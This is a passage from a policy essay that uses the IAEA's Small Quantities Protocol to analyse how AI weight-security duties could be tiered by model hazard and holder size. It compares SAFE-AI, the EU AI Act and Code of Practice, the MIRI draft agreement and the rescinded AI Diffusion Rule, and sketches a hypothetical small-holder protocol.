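A few states still have not amended their protocols. Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reports that Grossi told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that the agency had drawn conclusions for 179 states for the previous year. About 190 states are under safeguards, so around eleven had no conclusion, although some may lack one for other reasons. In a 2026 statement to the Board, published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the European Union complimented the states that had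 amended their protocols in 2025 but noted with concern that the agency could not draw conclusions for others.

A legislature can avoid much of this delay by amending a statute for everyone on the same day. A treaty on AI would face the same difficulty as the IAEA, and so would a developer that had promised light security terms in long licensing contracts. The IAEA's protocol had no end date, so a state that did nothing kept its exemption. A treaty or contract could instead grant the lighter terms for a fixed period, perhaps two years, after which the full duty would apply unless the terms were renewed.

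The Saudi case also suggests that a regulator should stop accepting applicants to a lighter tier while reviewing it. The Board's open discussion gave any state that wanted the original text several months to sign it, whether or not Saudi Arabia was trying to beat a deadline.

### Cost, capacity and sovereignty

Governments worried about what the reform would cost. Mayhew reports that some had no national system to account for nuclear material, and that some doubted they could meet the new duties. The agency held a seminar in September 2005 to answer questions about the technical, legal and financial effects, including those on its own budget. It has since offered training and advice, much as the US government does for small defence contractors.

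Mayhew records no sovereignty objections to the reform and says the decision caused almost no contention. This is surprising, because the Additional Protocol met such objections at about the same time. According to GAO, some governments were unwilling to accept intrusive inspections, and Brazil argued that the agency's inspections and requests for information went too far. The most likely reason is that the revised SQP mainly restored duties that states had already accepted in their safeguards agreements, while the Additional Protocol added new kinds of access.

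No diversion is known to have prompted the reform. ElBaradei's report said the agency had no credible information that any state with an SQP was working on nuclear weapons. In its 2020 and 2025 appeals to states still using the original text, the IAEA also based its argument on the missing reports and inspections, and cited no state that had abused its exemption.

A clean record is weak evidence that no state abused the protocol, because the agency had so few ways to find out. If three of the 76 states had been hiding forbidden work, and the agency had a 10 percent chance of discovering each one, it would have had a 73 percent chance (0.9³) of discovering none of them. If it had an 80 percent chance of discovering each one, the chance of missing all three would have been only 0.8 percent (0.2³), and a clean record would be much stronger evidence of compliance.

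The Board discussed waiting for a problem to appear in a particular country, but decided to act because the flaw was in the rules. A regulator of model weights has even more reason to act early, since a developer may never notice a theft and nobody can recall the stolen copies.

### Tiering by what a state holds

The protocol has no test of wealth, although many states with an SQP are developing countries. Saudi Arabia qualified despite its oil revenues, while a poor country with fuel in a single research reactor would not. The protocol is therefore a precedent for basing tiers on hazard, and it does not support exempting AI developers because their revenue is low.

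The Small Quantities Protocol based relief on a state's nuclear holdings, but most of the relief still went to states that needed it. Governments with the least capacity to run a nuclear accounting system usually had nothing to account for, so the rule reduced their duties without anyone measuring their budgets. A hazard-based rule for AI weights would likewise reduce the duties of most small firms, but not those of a small firm with a hazardous model.

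The IAEA also sorts states above the lighter tier by hazard. For many of them, it estimates how long the state would need to obtain material for a weapon by each route, and groups the routes by time: two years or less, two to five years, and five years or more. It checks short routes and more sensitive materials more often and more intensively. In nearly every state where the agency has applied the latest version of this method, the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell.

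The method considers a state's technical abilities, which are something like size, as well as its material. A state with an advanced nuclear industry could turn the same uranium into a weapon faster than a state with none. For stolen weights, the corresponding factor is the thief's ability to use them, which does not depend on the holder's size.

### Who checks that a holder qualifies

Eligibility for a lighter tier is easier to check when it depends on a fact that the claimant must report for other reasons. Size-based tiering has this advantage because companies report their revenue to tax authorities whether or not an AI law applies to them. A regulator can therefore usually test a developer's claim that its revenue is below $500 million. The original SQP was difficult to police because it suspended the duties that would have produced the evidence of eligibility.

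Some AI rules have a similar flaw. A developer that estimates its training run at 9 × 10^25 operations is below the compute threshold in California, New York and Illinois, and those laws do not require it to file anything. The state therefore has no figure to check unless it opens an investigation. A capability threshold would have the same problem if a firm could avoid mandatory testing by declaring its own model harmless.

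The 2005 reform shows that a regulator can avoid this flaw by keeping only a few requirements. The revised protocol requires an initial report, notice before the most important change and acceptance of occasional inspections. Equivalent rules for weights would require a developer to declare the models it holds, give notice before acquiring a more capable one and consent to testing. A thirty-person firm could write the declaration in an afternoon, because few such firms hold more than a handful of models.

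### Material that leaves traces and files that do not

The revised protocol works partly because nuclear material is hard to hide. Inspectors can find traces of past work by sampling equipment and surfaces. Samples taken in North Korea between 1992 and 1994 contradicted the government's account of how much plutonium it had separated and when. Analysing a sample took two to three months on average in 2005, but the traces last long enough that the delay doesn't matter.

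A holder of model weights can destroy the evidence much more easily. It can copy the file to an encrypted drive, erase the original and remove the drive before an inspector arrives. The inspector might still find access logs or payments for computing, but a dishonest holder could alter the logs and also use the computers for other work. An inspection that finds no weights is therefore weaker evidence than a clean set of samples from a nuclear site.

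A state also usually needs years to build a reactor, so if it notifies the IAEA when it decides to build, inspectors have plenty of time to study the design and plan their visits. A regulator notified at the start of a large AI training run has weeks or months. But a licensee can acquire an equally dangerous model without any construction or training, and at one gigabyte a second, a two-terabyte model transfers in about 33 minutes.

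The revised SQP allows states to report imports and exports annually, which would be far too slow for transfers of model weights. A licensee could receive a hazardous model in January and have it stolen in February, ten months before it had to report that it no longer qualified for light duties. If developers had to report whom they supply, the regulator would need the report before the transfer.

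## Rules that combine hazard and size

California, New York and Illinois impose their main duties only on developers with both a large training run and large revenue. Of the four hypothetical holders, only the large firm with the hazardous model would owe those duties. If either condition were enough, the duties would also reach the small firm with a hazardous model and the large firm with a harmless photo-sharpening model. A more careful rule bases the level of protection on the model and uses the holder's size only to adjust terms such as paperwork, deadlines, outside help and fines. Only the two firms with hazardous models would then owe full protection.

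Mitch and colleagues found a principle they call proportionality in most of the American security regimes they studied: requirements should fit both the risk an organisation presents and what it can manage. These aims conflict when a small firm has a hazardous model, because the firm presents a high risk but can manage little, so a combined rule has to specify which takes priority.

### SAFE-AI's compute tiers

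Mitch and colleagues sketch a compulsory regime called SAFE-AI, with tiers at 10^23 and 10^26 operations. Congress would create it by statute, and a new institute in the Department of Commerce would run it. A five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would set the thresholds. Developers would register each model through a secure portal and state its estimated training compute, its type and the source of the computing power. Registration would apply even in the lowest tier, so the regulator would have a compute estimate to check, which the three state laws do not provide.

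Even the lowest tier could impose strict security duties on small developers. Every covered developer would have to meet a baseline list of controls, which Mitch and colleagues suggest could roughly match SL3. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 10^22 operations cost $10,000 at the same rate. Under that baseline, a start-up that spent $10,000 on computing for a small language model would need approximately SL3 security, although it could certify its own compliance. The Department of Commerce would decide which laboratories the regime covers, so it could leave such firms out.

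The middle tier covers efficient developers much better than the state laws do. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the earlier estimate, far below the state thresholds but well inside this tier. A developer that kept a similar model private would have to apply the baseline controls and undergo a yearly audit. An ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would stay above the 10^23 threshold for about six years if the compute needed fell threefold a year, and for about two and a half years if it fell sixteenfold a year.

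The same ability would drop out of the top tier almost immediately, and that is the only tier that requires protection against state attackers. Training compute is a reasonable guide to whether a model needs any serious protection, but a poor guide to whether a foreign intelligence service would gain much by stealing it. If the board lowered the 10^26 threshold, harmless models would move up along with the dangerous one, whereas a capability test could move up only the dangerous one.

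Mitch and colleagues also sketch a voluntary regime for models that federal agencies use. It sets the security level by the sensitivity of the agency's data. A model that handles personnel records would need SL1 to SL3, and one that analyses Top Secret intelligence would need SL5. These tiers reflect the harm from tampering with the model, not from stealing it, so a model that could help make a biological weapon would stay in the lowest tier if the agency used it only for personnel records.

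### Fines and deadlines that vary

SAFE-AI accounts for size mainly through its fines. A late incident report might cost $100,000 to $500,000, and repeated failure to install core controls might cost up to $10 million. For the most serious violations, the fine might start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, so the large firm in the example would reach its cap of $100 million after 18 days. The small firm's cap is $400,000, which is less than the top fine for a late report.

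A laboratory with no revenue would have a cap of zero, however much its investors had given it. Basing the cap on revenue or yearly spending, whichever is larger, would fix this. It would not help much with the thirty-person firm. The regulator would need a stronger remedy there, such as ordering the firm to move the weights to a secure host.

SAFE-AI bases repair deadlines on the severity of the problem rather than the size of the firm. A laboratory would have perhaps 30 days to correct a critical security failure and 90 days for a moderate one. If a laboratory with weak security has a 10 percent chance per year of having its weights stolen, the chance is about 0.9 percent over 30 days, 2.6 percent over 90 days, and 5.1 percent over the 180 days that the Defense Department allows its contractors. Compliance officers could adjust the deadlines at monthly meetings, where a small firm could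 ask for more time. For a hazardous model, they could grant an extension only if the firm takes the weights offline.

### Europe's presumption and the power to designate

The European Union's AI Act reserves its cybersecurity duty for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this class. Its developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Article 55 requires the developer to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, regardless of the developer's revenue.

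The EU therefore uses compute as a first filter, then allows evidence about a model to exempt it if it is above the threshold or include it if it is below. But the Commission can designate a smaller model only if it learns that the model is dangerous, and the developer does not have to notify anyone. DeepSeek's V3 would fall below the threshold, whereas SAFE-AI would cover a model like it automatically.

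Developers of general-purpose models generally have to keep technical records that the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises them, can request. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the standard form includes the computing power used in training, and developers should keep the record for at least ten years. The compute figure could help the AI Office decide which models to examine, although it does not show whether a model has dangerous abilities.

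According to the European Commission, a model can also enter the systemic-risk class if it has a significant impact on the EU's internal market for reasons other than its capability. Market impact is closer to a measure of size than of hazard. A popular but mediocre model may deserve scrutiny for its effects on users, even though a thief would gain little by stealing it.

### A goal that the developer sets

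Article 55 does not define "adequate", and most of the practical detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The Code is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the law. A developer that signs must set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its measures should stop. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects, and it must reflect the model's current and expected capabilities.

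The required attackers correspond most closely to RAND's SL3. State attackers come in only if the developer expects them. Two developers with equally hazardous models could therefore set different goals, as they can under California's law. Unlike California's law, though, the Code sets a minimum list of attackers and a list of controls:

- The developer keeps a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights, with alerts if anyone copies them to an unmanaged device.
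- It encrypts stored weights to a standard of at least 256 bits and decrypts them only into temporary memory.
- It reviews at least every six months which people and programs can reach the weights, and limits how fast data can leave.
- It checks the backgrounds of employees and contractors who have or could get access.
- It tests its defences with simulated attacks and, where its own expertise falls short, with outside reviews.

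A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, for example because its computer systems are unusual. It may also phase in the controls as the model becomes more capable during training. The European Commission's Code applies before release and calls for developers to forecast when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their previous models. Such a forecast could give a developer time to build secure facilities, which is also an aim of provisional classification.

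The Code's listed concessions for small and medium-sized firms concern reporting and testing, and its security commitment has no lower standard for them. These firms may put less detail in their reports to the AI Office, to the extent that their size and capacity require, and may be exempt from some reporting commitments. They may also ask the office for help in finding outside evaluators and in monitoring their models after release. Among the rules now in use, the Code comes closest to basing the level of protection on the model and the other terms of compliance on the firm's size.

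The concession could go to firms that do not need it. The EU usually defines a small or medium-sized firm as one with fewer than 250 staff and either no more than €50 million in turnover or no more than €43 million in assets. A laboratory with forty employees, no sales and billions in the bank could qualify. However, a firm may omit detail only as far as its capacity requires, which should limit the problem because such a laboratory could afford to write a full report.

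### The exemption for models behind a downloadable one

The Code exempts a model from the whole security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This exemption is close to measuring hazard by what a theft would add to the models already public, and it applies to companies of any size.

The one-sentence exemption does not explain how to compare models that are good at different things. Suppose a small firm's model scores below the best open-weight model overall but above it in biology. The firm can leave the model almost unguarded if "capabilities" means general ability, but not if it means each dangerous ability separately. The Code tells readers to interpret its terms in light of systemic risk, which favours comparing each dangerous ability. The Commission could remove the doubt by confirming that interpretation.

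The Code is stricter when a developer wants to skip some safety work because its model is no riskier than an earlier one. The new model must not score more than negligibly higher than the earlier one on any relevant test, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. The developer must also leave a wide margin for measurement errors and for gaps in what it knows about the earlier model. The security exemption would be much harder to misuse if it had the same conditions.

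The security commitment ends when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A developer cannot escape the duty simply by publishing a dangerous model, because the Code separately forbids release unless the developer has judged the systemic risk acceptable. This safeguard is weaker because the developer makes that judgement itself. The commitment also makes clear that weights need protection until anyone can download them, which avoids the argument in California over "unreleased" weights.

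### The first European requests

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to models, require developers to correct problems and impose fines. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as artificialintelligenceact.eu notes. That delay matters less for weight security than for other duties, because by then open-weight models will probably be more capable than most of them.

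The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the large firm in the example, that is $150 million. The small firm could owe €15 million, which is more than three-quarters of its yearly revenue. Unlike SAFE-AI's cap, a fine of that size exceeds the yearly cost of security in the example. The Commission may impose less than the maximum, so it can take a firm's circumstances into account.

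The European Commission first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of binding requests, one on safety and security and one on copyright. The security requests cover how developers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, and how they arrange outside evaluations and monitoring. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, after several hacking incidents involving AI models.

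Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said that only about ten companies received the security questions. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that she told reporters the Commission had chosen the firms with the most advanced models. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and several unnamed Chinese firms among the recipients of the Commission's requests. Virkkunen said about 20 companies received the copyright requests, while Mondaq reports more than 30.

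A request for information is a preliminary step, and if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of a model. The choice of recipients suggests that enforcement of a hazard-based rule may start much like enforcement of a size-based one. It is sensible for a regulator with limited staff to write to the ten leading developers first, but a small firm with a hazardous model well behind the frontier would be unlikely to hear from it.

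### Counting chips instead of copies

Some proposed agreements between states address the hazard earlier by limiting which models anyone may train. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one such draft, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risks of superhuman AI. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no approval. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

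These limits apply to the training run and the chips, so large and small companies face the same thresholds. They also create a lighter tier for small quantities, which makes more sense for chips than for weights. Inspectors can count chips, and someone evading the limits who needs a thousand chips has to collect them all, whereas a thief needs only one copy of a model.

A limit of 16 chips would slow a thief down but might not stop him from using a stolen model. Sixteen H100s have about 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, so a two-terabyte model would not fit. If the thief stored each weight at half the precision, the model would shrink to about one terabyte and fit, probably with some loss of quality.

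The chip limit would also have to shrink. Scher and colleagues note that if the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, the cluster size that needs monitoring will fall at the same rate. Sixteen chips would become about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. Ordinary computers might eventually be enough to reach that ability, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research into better training methods.

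Their plan concentrates on preventing dangerous training, but they acknowledge that once a model exists that could cause catastrophic harm in use, governments have to control its use as well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would control copies more directly, by confining them to a few data centres. It doesn't offer small holders lighter duties, because most of them would have no copy.

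### The American rule on exported weights

In January 2025, the US Department of Commerce published the short-lived AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. It also set security standards for storing such weights abroad. It did not restrict weights that were already published.

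The department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. The rule therefore provides a design but almost no evidence of how that design works. Its advantage is that its conditions depend on where a copy of the model is going, as in the nuclear convention's rule on exports, and not on who trained the model.

Under the rule, a buyer in most countries could obtain up to roughly 1,700 advanced chips without an individual licence, and those chips did not count against its country's quota. The rule had no similar allowance for a small number of copies of a controlled model.

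The rule did not cover licensees inside the United States, because sending them the weights was not an export. It also did not cover hazardous models trained with less than 10^26 operations. A domestic rule could close both gaps by applying the conditions to every transfer and classifying models by what they can do.

### A small-holder protocol for weights

Several of the proposals cited here draw on the IAEA, but none is modelled on its Small Quantities Protocol (SQP). The hypothetical protocol below shows how an equivalent for model weights might work. It copies the revised SQP but replaces the limits on the mass of nuclear material with a test of each model.

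| Part | Revised SQP | Hypothetical protocol for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Initial report of nuclear material | List of non-public models, where each copy is and who supplied it, renewed every year |
| Eligibility | Small holdings and no existing or planned facility | No model that would let a thief do more serious harm than the best public models; an untested model does not qualify |
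| Inspection | The IAEA may inspect | The regulator may inspect at short notice and test any declared model |
| End of the lighter terms | When the state decides to build a facility | Before a more hazardous model arrives, or after two years without renewal |

The declaration needs a minimum model size, because a large company may have thousands of small, low-risk models such as spam filters. It could cover models trained with more than 10^23 operations, plus any model trained on dangerous biological data. The regulator would compare each holder's list with reports from the developers that supplied the models. It could then easily detect when a licensee left a model off its list, but would have difficulty detecting a model that a firm had trained secretly.

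Suppose a thirty-person firm qualifies on 1 March 2027 with one harmless model, and on 1 June it agrees to license a hazardous one. The hazardous model's developer must notify the regulator before sending the weights, and may not send them unless the firm then shows that it meets SL3 or names a secure host that does. A firm that wants to train its own model gives notice before the training run and receives a provisional classification. In either case, delay leaves the firm without the model, whereas under the original SQP a state kept its exemption during a delay.

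The firm's size would affect only the paperwork and the price. A small firm could use a standard form, pay a reduced fee for tests and receive a subsidy towards the cost of a host. A large firm would pay full price for the same level of protection.

The eligibility test is the weakest part. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that nuclear safeguards rely on measurable quantities and that AI capabilities have no equivalent. An agency that copied the IAEA without solving this problem would lack the knowledge that makes the IAEA work. Comparing a model with the best public one is easier than measuring its danger on an absolute scale, but the comparison can still miss an ability.

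This problem grows with the number of holders that qualify. Using the earlier test figures, a model that passes one test still has a 5.3 percent chance of being hazardous. If 40 lightly protected holders each had one such model and a 10 percent yearly chance of theft, the chance of losing at least one hazardous model in a year would be about 19 percent. If each model had to pass two independent tests, that chance would fall to just under 5 percent. The second test would therefore be worth requiring unless the first was much more reliable than in this example.

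Inspectors would also need to be able to threaten penalties. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests that participating states could respond to serious violations of an agreement by imposing export controls and cutting off access to shared computing power. Losing computing power would hurt a holder that wanted to run its model, but it would not recover a stolen copy. The regulator should therefore be able to require a holder to move the weights to a secure host or delete them while it still controls them.

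A regulator could introduce the protocol in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the IAEA's early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that an AI agency's powers could grow in the same way. Starting with declarations and reports from suppliers would be cheapest. The lighter security terms should wait until the tests and inspections are ready, to avoid repeating the mistake of the original SQP.

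In a treaty, the state would make the declaration and would have to count every model copy on its territory. A small country with no AI developers may have a large data centre where a foreign company runs hazardous models. If the declaration covered only models that the country's own firms had trained, the country would qualify for the lighter tier while holding some of the copies most worth stealing.

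### The four holders under each design

The comparison depends on how the firms obtained their models. Suppose the large firm trained its hazardous model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The small firm either used more efficient methods to train its own with 2 × 10^24, or runs a licensed copy of the large firm's. No public model matches either firm's hazardous model. The photo-sharpening models are specialised, harmless and cheap to train.

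| Holder | SAFE-AI | EU AI Act and Code | AI Diffusion Rule, had it stayed in force | Hypothetical protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm, hazardous model | Protection against states, regular audits | Security goal and controls | Licence or exception needed to send weights abroad | Full duty |
| Small firm, hazardous model it trained | Baseline controls, yearly audit, fines up to $400,000 | No security duty unless the Commission designates the model | None | Full duty, with financial help |
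| Small firm, licensed hazardous model | No direct duty | No direct duty | Conditions only if the weights go abroad | Full duty before it receives the weights |
| Large firm, harmless model | None | None | None | None |
| Small firm, harmless model | None | None | None | None |

All four designs spare the harmless models, so they avoid the less serious of the two mistakes. They differ in how they treat the small firm with a hazardous model. SAFE-AI gives that firm real duties if it trained the model, though weaker ones than the large firm has. The European rules could give it the same security duty as the large firm, but only after the Commission noticed the model. Under the MIRI draft, neither firm could train its hazardous model, because both training runs exceed 10^24 operations.

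SAFE-AI and the European rules both place their duties on developers, so neither covers a small firm that holds a licensed copy of the weights. The Code's register of every location that stores the weights could help, since it should include licensees' copies. A short clause could build on the register by forbidding the developer to send weights to anyone who does not meet the security goal for that model. The clause would need no threshold for the licensee's revenue or research budget. If a small customer could not meet the goal, the developer could share the cost by running the model for it.
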